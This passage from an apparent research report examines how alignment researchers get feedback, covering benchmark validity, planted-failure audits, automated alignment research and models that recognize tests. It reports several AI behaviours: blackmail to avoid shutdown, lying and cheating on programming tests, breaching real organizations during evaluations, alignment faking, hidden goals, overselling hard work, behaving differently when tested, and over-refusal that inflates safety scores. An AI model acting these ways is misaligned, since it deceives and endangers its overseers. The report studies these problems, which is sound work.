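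*“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli, 2010) examined 2,434 papers that tested a hypothesis. The share reporting at least partial support ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. Psychologists may choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true, but they may also have more freedom to interpret their data favorably or leave failures unpublished. In the model by Nissen and colleagues, unpublished failures help false claims gain acceptance, especially when tests are weak.

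These differences between sciences may not extend to the decisions that matter most for herding. Fanelli cites earlier research in which physicists agreed with each other about colleagues and research proposals roughly as much as sociologists did. The physical sciences have more settled knowledge, but researchers choose new topics at the frontier, where uncertainty may be similar in every field. In Fanelli's own data, the physical and social sciences differed clearly only in pure research. Papers in applied disciplines reported support for their hypotheses at uniformly high rates, and alignment resembles these disciplines in aiming at a practical result.

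## What alignment researchers say about their feedback

Physicists who wrote about the diphoton excess knew that new collider data would settle the matter within months, but alignment researchers have no such date. Many accept that if developers misjudge the goals of a system able to overpower people, there may be no second attempt. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn before the first attempt, and therefore about how scarce their evidence is.

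### A test that nobody can rehearse

The best-known pessimistic answer is in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of thinking). Yudkowsky thinks people would find out within a hundred years which alignment ideas work if they could go back and try again after every catastrophe, so he does not claim that alignment is impossible.

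Yudkowsky illustrates the value of retries with an example from machine learning. For decades, most neural networks used the sigmoid, a fairly complicated formula, to turn each unit's input into its output. Researchers then found that a much simpler rule worked far better: output the input if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Yudkowsky suspects that reliable alignment methods will look just as simple in hindsight, but that developers will still be using the equivalent of sigmoids when they face the first dangerous system.

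Developers have to train a system while it is too weak to do serious harm, then rely on that training once it is stronger. Yudkowsky considers this a drastic change of conditions, because a more capable system has options that weaker ones lacked. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) calls situations where an AI could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs". Researchers can't safely put a powerful system in such a situation to see what it does.

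Some problems may also stay hidden until late. A capable system might behave well to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky suggests guessing, for lack of anything better, that this problem appears about midway through the sequence of problems with superintelligent systems. About half of the problems would then first appear only after systems had begun to deceive. Researchers can try to create later problems early in a laboratory, but only problems they have foreseen, and a remedy for the laboratory version must also work on the real one.

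Testing can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, and no short test would have revealed the harm it did over decades of use. People can correct only the faults they notice, and training can make faults harder to notice. For this reason, alignment researchers still disagree about reinforcement learning from human feedback, even though it has clearly made current models better behaved. Some think it mostly removes the misbehavior people can see and leaves the rest better hidden. Others think it fixes some problems and hides others, so research on it could still determine whether alignment succeeds if the problem turns out to be moderately hard.

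When a colleague suggested that their disagreement was an empirical question, Yudkowsky (2016) doubted that evidence could settle it before mistakes became fatal. If simple learning systems misbehaved, he wrote, the colleague could answer that greater predictive power would fix the fault. A result that two people can explain equally well is weak evidence about who is right, however carefully someone measured it.

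Theoretical research has the same limitation, because theorists who reason about superintelligent agents draw on experience of a world that has never contained any.

### What researchers can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and developed reinforcement learning from human feedback there, thinks Yudkowsky conflates two claims. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can already build small-scale versions of alignment failures and test interpretability tools against standards the tools do not yet meet.

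He also responds to the argument about deception by arguing that researchers can study deceptive behavior in advance. The later problems matter only if researchers solve deception, and once they have, they can observe those problems and work on them. Deception is therefore not a reason to give up on the later problems.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), adds that people often predict behavior in situations they have never tested. He can be confident that his acquaintance Bob wouldn't stab him with a butcher knife, even though he has never handed Bob one. The comparison depends on how similar the tested and untested situations are, and people have long experience of how people like Bob behave with knives but none of superintelligent systems. Carlsmith accepts that an AI might deliberately spoil the evidence, and thinks experiments can help with this too.

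In most technical fields, failure eventually forces people to give up a bad method. But Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. Experience also won't clearly show which laboratory failures resemble the real danger. He concludes that having no second try makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science. Herding is largely an institutional problem, so his optimism is less reassuring on this point than it first seems.

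Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has for years been optimistic about learning by iteration. While at OpenAI, he told 80,000 Hours that researchers had an approach they could "actually iterate on". In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he supports this view with the record of 2025. Early that year, models that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning were lying and cheating on programming tests, and most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. This made him nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he says did not age well.

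Anthropic's researchers responded to the blackmail and similar behavior by adding some training data. According to Leike, the behavior fell to essentially zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on September 29, and stayed there. The previous Sonnet model had come out on May 22, so releasing a model, finding its faults and releasing a better one took about 130 days, a shorter cycle than in most of the historical cases in the previous section.

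Leike acknowledges that this record comes from present-day models, whose output people can still read and understand, so researchers are working "on easy mode". He calls aligning models whose actions people can't follow an unsolved problem, but he argues that researchers don't need to solve it directly. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He thinks they should be able to check its work because it is in their own field.

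Other researchers disagree even about present-day models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is harsher. Based mostly on its author's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it reports that these models' outputs on very hard tasks were quite often extremely misleading. Leike relies mainly on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving, and by that measure Opus 4.5 was the best aligned Claude model so far. Leike and the Redwood post could both be right, since a model may resist provocation and still oversell its work when nobody can easily check it. But if experts disagree this much about models they use every day, they are unlikely to agree soon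 about future ones.

### How far a result carries

Much of this dispute is about whether a result on one model will hold for a more powerful one. A simple calculation, original to this report, can show how much this matters. Suppose experiments show with certainty whether an approach works on today's models, but each new generation has a 10% chance of reversing the answer, so that an approach that worked stops working or one that failed starts to work.

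| Generations since the last test | Chance that the tested answer still holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 55% |

Researchers who retest the approach on every generation only have to predict one step ahead, so their evidence stays 90% reliable. Christiano's optimism depends partly on this. According to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, he expects AI progress to be gradual and fairly predictable, with each advance widely used before the next one builds on it. Yudkowsky would object to treating all the steps alike. The chance that the answer reverses may be much higher than 10% at the step where a system first becomes able to overpower people, and that is the one step researchers cannot test in advance.

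The calculation also suggests how a cascade could survive years of apparently relevant news, which seemed hard to explain under the standard theory. If the powerful systems are ten generations away, all experiments on today's models share the same limit, so even a thousand flawless ones together provide only as much information as one report with a precision of about 0.55.

In the earlier example of a cascade on an approach that does not work, one unfavorable report of this kind would interrupt the cascade, but researchers would still fall back into it about half the time. Further papers on the same models could not interrupt it again, because everyone would already know how the approach performs on them. Only a new generation of models, or a new argument about how results carry over, would provide fresh evidence.

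Researchers can't measure the 10% figure for systems that nobody has built. They can check how often results carried over between past generations of systems, which would at least show whether the early steps are small. That record would not be very reassuring to someone who expects the last step to be different.

### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith thinks the quality of feedback depends on the kind of alignment research. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it.

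| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | whether a clear measurement improved | reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks |
| Normal science | experiments, predictions and mathematics | showing that a model becomes misaligned after training on insecure code |
| Conceptual research | thinking and arguing | designing safety methods that nobody can test yet, or judging an overall strategy |

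In conceptual research, as Carlsmith uses the term, people think and argue, come to a view, and never get to see the answer, or at least not by the time they need it. Requiring deep thought is not enough to make research conceptual in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because other physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. His main examples outside alignment are philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debates. People in these fields have disagreed persistently, and he considers their record of progress much weaker than that of the sciences.

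Many alignment researchers do work that Carlsmith classes as normal science, and in some ways their feedback is unusually good. Unlike neuroscientists, who have limited access to a living brain, they can examine and alter every part of a model. They can also repeat an experiment as fast as a computer will run it. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* likewise argues that safety research is not drastically different from research in other fields, but accepts that its value is much harder to verify because nobody can safely try the techniques on a superintelligent system.

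That reservation matters a lot for herding because normal science gives alignment researchers quick, precise evidence about how a method affects today's models, but may leave them with as little evidence about outcomes as before.

Work can move from one category to another as models improve, even if nobody finds a better way to argue about it. When researchers first discussed AI systems faking good behavior, no model could do it. By 2024, as Carlsmith notes, Greenblatt and colleagues could induce this behavior in Claude and study it. Researchers who had dropped such a topic because it was untestable would have left just before evidence became available.

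Researchers can also wait years for clear feedback. Carlsmith's examples of early conceptual work include three 2018 proposals for scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people evaluate work they could not judge well alone. Leike writes that his team spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for difficult tasks without clear right answers, did not make much progress, and does not really know why. More than seven years after the proposals, researchers could run the experiments but could not tell whether the idea was wrong or the tasks were unsuitable. Alzheimer's researchers faced a similar ambiguity each time an amyloid drug failed.

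### Choosing what to work on

Carlsmith mentions deciding how to prioritize between empirical projects as one use of conceptual research. The choice of topic, which is the central decision in any research cascade, therefore falls under conceptual research, the category with the weakest feedback. A researcher who studies a model's internal workings may get a clear answer from every experiment, but she can't learn from any experiment whether she should have spent the year on something else.

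When people can't judge a piece of research directly, they can judge how it came about. Carlsmith gives the example of a reader who can't follow the physics in a string theory textbook but can still consider the authors' reputations and whether other experts reviewed the book. He points out that this kind of evidence matters more when people are less able to assess the work itself. Reputation and peer review consist largely of other people's opinions, so researchers with little evidence of their own about which approaches work have good reason to rely on one another. Akerlof and Michaillat's model predicts that in this situation a small bias among evaluators can allow a worse approach to persist. Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work in their field is good.

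Yudkowsky thinks the field cannot recognize progress as a result. He says almost everyone in AI safety chooses problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success. He expects that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise, because funders can't tell good work from bad either. He is slightly more hopeful about promising generous payment for good work after it is done, separate from grants to people who might do good work later. Such prizes would reward people for being right rather than fashionable. But a judge would still have to recognize good work eventually, and researchers would need other income until then.

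Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else, makes a milder version of the same complaint. He writes that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the main difficulties, partly because people gravitate to the most tractable research and are not too picky about which problems it helps with. He adds that researchers in other fields often pick problems because they are tractable or only just out of reach, whereas alignment researchers took on theirs because it was important, and nobody has made sure that it is solvable.

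Agreement between two critics this different is some evidence that they are right. But both were describing the field in 2022 from their own experience, without a sample, and each had a research program that competed with the work he was criticizing. The drift they describe also need not be a cascade. A thousand researchers who each prefer a problem they can solve will end up on similar topics even if none of them knows what the others chose.

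Concentrating on work that experiments can check may even be a sound plan. Carlsmith recommends automating empirical alignment research first, because people can evaluate it, and then using a lot of that automated research to learn how far to trust AI systems with conceptual research. Leike reports that AI already writes almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll he describes, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. He does not give the number of managers or the exact question. Their answers indicate how much they think the tools speed up their work, but not whether that work will succeed.

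Automation could make herding worse if the AI systems doing the research are alike. A commenter on Leike's post argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or of a few closely related models, would tend to make the same mistakes. In the worked example, a majority of a hundred independent researchers would be right about 98% of the time, but a hundred copies that all made the same errors would be right only 60% of the time, and their unanimity would look very convincing.

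Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's more recent view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. People in the standard cascade model join only when the odds are better than even, so alignment researchers who share Christiano's view would never join a topic if they followed that rule. Those who do join must be asking where one more person would help most. A large crowd on a topic is then a reason to go elsewhere, unless plenty of useful work remains there. A field whose members all reasoned this way would herd much less than the standard model predicts, but researchers who also need jobs and publications may not be free to reason this way.

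### When models broke into real organizations

In 2026, researchers also got evidence from outside the laboratory. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some run as early as April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

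The breaches showed that the barrier between the tests and the outside world had failed, and that the models' training did not then prevent harm. Outsiders learned this three to four months after the first evaluation. That is quick compared with a medical trial, but about as long as the interval between two of the Claude releases that Leike describes. In that time, people outside the company could have chosen topics, applied for grants and finished papers without knowing about the breaches.

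It is less clear what the breaches revealed about the models' goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a 2026 post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, lists complaints about the company by its critic Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. If a model mistook a real company for a practice target, researchers would need to improve the test conditions. If it noticed the difference and carried on, they would need to improve its training. Researchers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same event about which topic deserves more work.

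The company also has the most complete records of what its models did and the most to lose if those records are interpreted unfavorably. Independent investigators with access to the records would therefore improve the evidence even if they found no new incidents.

Leike had reported in January that blackmail and similar behavior had practically disappeared from Anthropic's tests. The breaches do not contradict him, because breaking into outside systems during a security exercise is a different kind of misbehavior. But they show that a good result on one kind of failure is weak evidence about another, even when the models come from the same company and are only months apart.

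Failures of this kind are much easier to observe than successes. As an invented example, suppose that a sound approach never leads to a certain kind of failure, while a flawed one leads to it once in every 100 opportunities. A single failure shows that the approach is flawed, but evidence that it is sound builds up slowly. Someone who starts at even odds needs about 290 opportunities without a failure to become 95% confident that the approach is sound. If a flawed approach fails only once in 10,000 opportunities, she needs about 29,000. And if a system misbehaves only when it could succeed in taking control, she learns nothing from days when it has no such chance, however many there are.

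A visible failure also seldom shows which approach was at fault. Developers train each model with many methods at once and surround it with monitoring and access restrictions that can fail separately. An incident is strong evidence that the whole combination was not good enough, but much weaker evidence about any one research topic, unless investigators can work out which part should have prevented the harm and why it did not. Approaches that no developer has adopted do not appear in the incident record, so even a complete and prompt account of every failure would not show that one of them would have worked.

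## Benchmark gains and demonstrations as substitutes for outcomes

Alignment researchers mostly judge their approaches by proxies such as benchmark scores and demonstrations on current models. The earlier cascade calculations assumed that public reports, however noisy, are right more often than wrong. But a proxy can err consistently in one direction, in which case more reports may strengthen a mistaken cascade. Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem.

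### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. In the 1980s, doctors treating heart attack survivors used extra heartbeats as a surrogate for death. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains why they expected drugs that suppressed extra beats to save lives. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, which makes extra beats common, and these can turn into a fatal rhythm.

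The US Food and Drug Administration approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to find out whether suppressing extra beats prevented sudden death. The investigators randomized only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so, judged by the proxy, treatment worked for everyone in the comparison. In 1989 they stopped giving flecainide and a similar drug, encainide. Of the 755 patients taking either drug, 63 had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. A second phase tested a third drug and ended ahead of schedule in 1992 because more patients died on that drug too.

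An earlier trial of a related drug, lorcainide, could have served as a warning. In 1980, investigators gave lorcainide to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. According to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, nine patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with one on the placebo. Among those still available for testing in week six, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe irregular rhythms, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. The investigators concluded that the drug worked against irregular rhythms and did not publish the trial until 1993. The deaths may have made the drug look better on this surrogate measure, since nobody could record irregular rhythms in patients who had died.

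In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed three conditions for a valid surrogate: the treatment must change the surrogate, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Extra heartbeats met the first two conditions but failed the third, because the drugs also harmed the heart in ways that did not show up in the count of extra beats. Checking the third condition requires data on outcomes. Statisticians now often compare many trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome.

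Alignment researchers could run a weaker check of this kind on past models by asking whether methods that improved a benchmark score also led to fewer failures once people used the model.

Doctors may also have overreacted to CAST. Its results restricted the use of flecainide for decades, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning from CAST to related drugs and other heart conditions without relevant data, and that later trials excluded the patients who could have provided that data. A precise unfavorable report could have a similar effect in the earlier cascade model.

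### When a proxy prolongs a wrong cascade

The following calculation, which is original to this report, uses the earlier example in which two researchers have joined an approach that does not work and everyone after them copies. Readers believe that public reports on the approach have a precision of 0.7. In fact, the reports are proxy results, which are unfavorable only 40% of the time when an approach does not work. Because readers assume a precision of 0.7, the cascade ends as soon as unfavorable reports outnumber favorable ones by one.

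If the reports were as good as readers think, unfavorable reports would always come to outnumber favorable ones and end the cascade, after 2.5 reports on average. But when each report is unfavorable with probability 0.4 and favorable with probability 0.6, the chance that this ever happens is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. In the remaining third of cases, the cascade never ends.

| How often the proxy flags a useless approach | Chance that the cascade ever ends | Average number of reports when it does end |
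|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 2.5 |
| 55% | 100% | 10 |
| 45% | 82% | 10 |
| 40% | 67% | 5 |
| 30% | 43% | 2.5 |

In this example, a proxy that flags useless approaches more than half the time always ends the cascade eventually. If it flags them less than half the time, the cascade either ends early or probably never ends, which is why the averages in the last column fall again. After 20 reports, 12 of them favorable, readers see a 98% chance that the useless approach works.

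The proxy results delay the end of the cascade even after evidence about the real outcome starts to arrive. Suppose these new reports really do have a precision of 0.7. With no proxy results, the cascade would end once unfavorable reports led by one, which takes 2.5 reports on average. After the 20 proxy results, unfavorable reports must lead by five, which takes 12.5 on average.

Misplaced trust in the proxy causes this harm. Suppose the proxy gives favorable results for 70% of approaches that work and 60% of those that don't. A reader who knew both figures and started with 50% confidence that an approach works would move only to 54% after a favorable result and to 43% after an unfavorable one. If all readers discounted the results this way, the wrong cascade would eventually end.

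A simple formula gives the cost of shared errors. When *n* evaluations are equally noisy and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average carries as much information as this many independent evaluations:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation is 0.2, 100 evaluations are worth about five independent ones. The first ten are worth 3.6, and even a million would not be worth more than five. Someone who counted all 100 separately would make much the same mistake as the participants in Dasaratha and He's experiment.

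### What safety benchmarks measure

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the Center for AI Safety, tested whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond how capable a model was. The researchers combined the results of 12 ordinary capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. They scored the safety benchmarks so that higher always meant safer.

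| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | resisting tricks that elicit harmful help | −0.31 |
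| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capability or the computing power used in training. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. They recommended that anyone who creates a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability.

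A benchmark that correlates highly with capability across models can still be useful for comparing methods on a single model. For example, the Brier score combines a model's accuracy with how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across language models, but it can still help researchers compare ways of improving one model's confidence estimates. The problem for herding arises when people compare scores over time. If a score rises whenever companies train larger models, researchers on that topic will see steady progress even if their own work contributes nothing, so the score could favor a useless approach most of the time.

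Ren and colleagues also suggested that research by well-known safety researchers tends to count as safety research by default. They did not test this, but it is close to what a cascade model would predict when the work itself is hard to judge.

Their models are now old, but more recent work has found similar problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks in the same category, though for privacy and unsafe behavior the correlation with capability was negative. These findings held both for models released before October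 2024 and for later ones.

Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between tests doesn't necessarily mean the tests are poor, because a word like "bias" may cover several separate problems. That explanation is hard to apply to BBQ, a bias test that companies often report as their only measure of bias when they release a model. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

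Safety scores measure some things besides capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explained 77% of the variation. One was how strictly a model refuses requests. Two tests of refusing harmful requests correlated with each other at 0.89, and both correlated at about −0.7 with a test of answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. A company could therefore improve its scores on the two refusal tests by making its model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

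In the analysis by Desai and colleagues, benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models similarly, and sharing a format predicted this about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. When the formats were grouped only into AI-graded and all others, benchmarks that shared a subject no longer agreed more than those that didn't. A method that AI graders score highly could therefore do well on many benchmarks, and readers might mistake this for broad evidence that it works.

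Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, are even harder to summarize in one number. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model must decide whether records of an agent's behavior are unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure. Five of the 21 models scored lower, even though all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

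Wang and colleagues also nearly drew a false conclusion from a small sample. In seven models, those that were better at recognizing harmless records seemed more likely to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. In 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. If researchers had started a new topic based on the first result, they would have been pursuing a correlation that depended on which models happened to be tested first.

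Few benchmark developers check for such problems. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. In that review, 53.4% of the benchmarks came with some evidence that they measured what their developers claimed, and only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Benchmark scores nevertheless affect evaluations before release and guidelines for buying AI systems, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026).

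### Demonstrations and planted failures

A demonstration can be more informative than a benchmark score because researchers choose the model and the conditions themselves. What people can infer from it depends on what caused the failure.

| Demonstration | What it can establish | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers cause a failure in a model | the failure is possible | how often it occurs without their help |
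| A method finds or fixes a planted failure | the method can work when researchers know the answer | whether it works on failures nobody planted |
| A method fixes a failure from ordinary training | the method reduces a failure people can already measure | whether it works on stronger models or undiscovered failures |

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a simple example of a deliberately induced failure. Researchers train a model on conversations in which users offer correct answers and the model confirms them, and the model then also confirms incorrect answers. One such result refutes a claim that the failure cannot happen, but even a hundred would not show how common it is in ordinary models, because researchers designed the training to produce the failure.

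Africa and Mani explain that researchers plant failures because they often don't know the truth about natural ones. If an auditor reports that an ordinary model has no hidden goal, nobody can check. Marks and colleagues (2025) solved this by having one team train a model to pursue the objective of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to avoid revealing that objective. Other teams then tried to discover it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams succeeded but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to it failed.

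*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country. Auditors' success varied greatly with how the behavior was planted. They found behaviors planted through invented documents more easily than those planted through examples of the behavior, and additional training against confessing made auditing even harder.

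This is a serious limitation if natural failures resemble the harder cases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes evidence that training on a narrow task leaves readable traces in a model's internal activity that help auditors identify the training's purpose. A failure that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such traces. An auditing method could therefore look successful mainly because it detects the traces left by deliberately planting a failure.

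Researchers also cannot measure how often auditors would wrongly flag a harmless model if every model in the collection has a hidden misaligned behavior. Auditors in these studies have to identify the specific behavior, so they could not succeed by always answering "misaligned". But a company auditing a real model would need to know the false alarm rate before acting on an alarm.

### Automated researchers and natural failures

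In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten failures that ordinary training had left in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tested them and shared their results for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor and was scored on three to five benchmarks. If it failed to improve even one benchmark, it scored zero.

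The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced misbehavior in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI tests another for misbehavior by inventing scenarios and conversing with it. Because nobody selected methods by their Petri results, these audits are better evidence than the benchmark scores.

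The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures the humans worked on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure for each failure was the best of about 150 attempts.

In one version of the study, agents saw only one benchmark, and their gains on it were a poor proxy for gains on others. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing, their best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and lowered the score on the other. Three larger teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and their gains also barely transferred to other benchmarks.

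Chen and colleagues had to reject many methods in the jailbreak experiment because the models refused too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed only 29%. Ranking the methods by that benchmark alone would have put the rejected ones first.

Even a good combination of benchmarks may not show which of the better methods is best. In Petri audits for deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method scored 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. A method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, worse than no training, although its benchmark score had improved. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two failures, so they leave open whether this pattern holds generally. If it does,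 benchmark scores could help researchers discard poor methods but not choose among good ones.

For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this kind of convergence to the dominant literature. When they gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The agents were copies of one model and had read the same survey, so they may have agreed without following one another. Despite converging, they switched techniques when a different one scored better, as they did on jailbreaks, with results available about an hour after training began.

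In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, so the comparison lacks the independent test the main experiments had. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

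Fixing a measured failure may also make an unmeasured one worse. The agents' and the humans' best methods for reducing deception both used a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with or without pressure. Africa and Mani found that consistency training can reinforce misbehavior a model already has. Chen and colleagues cite this finding as a reason for treating all ten failures together in the Opus experiment, but doing so doesn't cover failures for which nobody has written a test.

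### When models recognize a test

Behavioral tests are informative only if a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes current measurements of alignment as focused on relatively surface-level properties. It raises the question of what could justify wide use of a model that is capable of extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory. Such a model might be safe, or it might avoid those actions only when it detects that it is being tested.

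Another original calculation shows how much a proxy can weaken when models recognize some tests. Suppose a test exposes a flawed model 70% of the time when the model does not recognize the test, and never when it does. If the model recognizes 29% of tests, its chance of exposure falls to about 50%. If it recognizes 43%, the chance falls to about 40%, the same as in the biased example above. Readers who still assumed the test exposed flawed models 70% of the time would then have a one-in-three chance of never abandoning a useless safety method.

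Chen and colleagues guarded against models recognizing tests when they ran their search on two larger open models. They rated each model from 1, for no sign of recognizing a test, to 10, for saying so unprompted and explaining how it knew. The untrained models averaged 1.000 and 1.002, and the researchers rejected any method that measurably raised the rating. These results are only partly reassuring, because both models are much weaker than today's leading ones, and a model that recognized a test without mentioning it would also score 1.

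Researchers can instead make tests harder to recognize. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared ordinary audits with more realistic ones. In the ordinary audits, the auditor typically announced a harmful purpose and the model refused, while the realistic audits presented the harmful request as routine professional work. In one scenario, after a senior lawyer dismissed the model's objection, the model drafted legal claims on grounds it had just called unsound in its own memo. Greater realism increased misbehavior by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in some scenarios and reduced misbehavior by GPT-5.5 in others.

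Models' ability to recognize tests may not explain all of these differences, since a harmful request is also easier to miss when it looks like ordinary work. Either way, a model's safety score depended heavily on how the auditor presented the request. People who use unrealistic audits to compare two alignment methods could therefore choose the less effective one.

### The case for imperfect proxies

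Proxies at least allow researchers to be proved wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that it is comparatively safe to let automated researchers work on failures that already have benchmarks, because tests chosen in advance show whether a fix works. An automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed on questions that people can settle only by judgment. The same argument applies to human researchers who favor their own approach.

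Bad results can be much more informative than good ones. Suppose 95% of the methods that would work on powerful systems pass a test on today's models, but so do 60% of the methods that would not work. If a method starts with even odds of working, passing raises its chances to 61% and failing lowers them to 11%. Researchers have used practical tests in this way on sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting models' internal activity. Failure is weaker evidence when good methods often fail early, as neural networks did.

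A flawed test can also be better than none once a herd has formed. The biased proxy in the earlier example eventually ended two-thirds of wrong cascades, none of which would have ended without public reports. But the same proxy does harm if a result appears before anyone has chosen. Readers who trust it at 0.7 will follow it regardless of their own signals, so a useless approach attracts everyone 60% of the time. Without the early result, it would attract a lasting cascade only 37% of the time.

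Even if the proxy test did not improve, readers who knew how often it favored useless approaches would give an early favorable result less weight than their own signals, so that result alone could not start a cascade.

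## Two alignment research lines that gained and lost researchers

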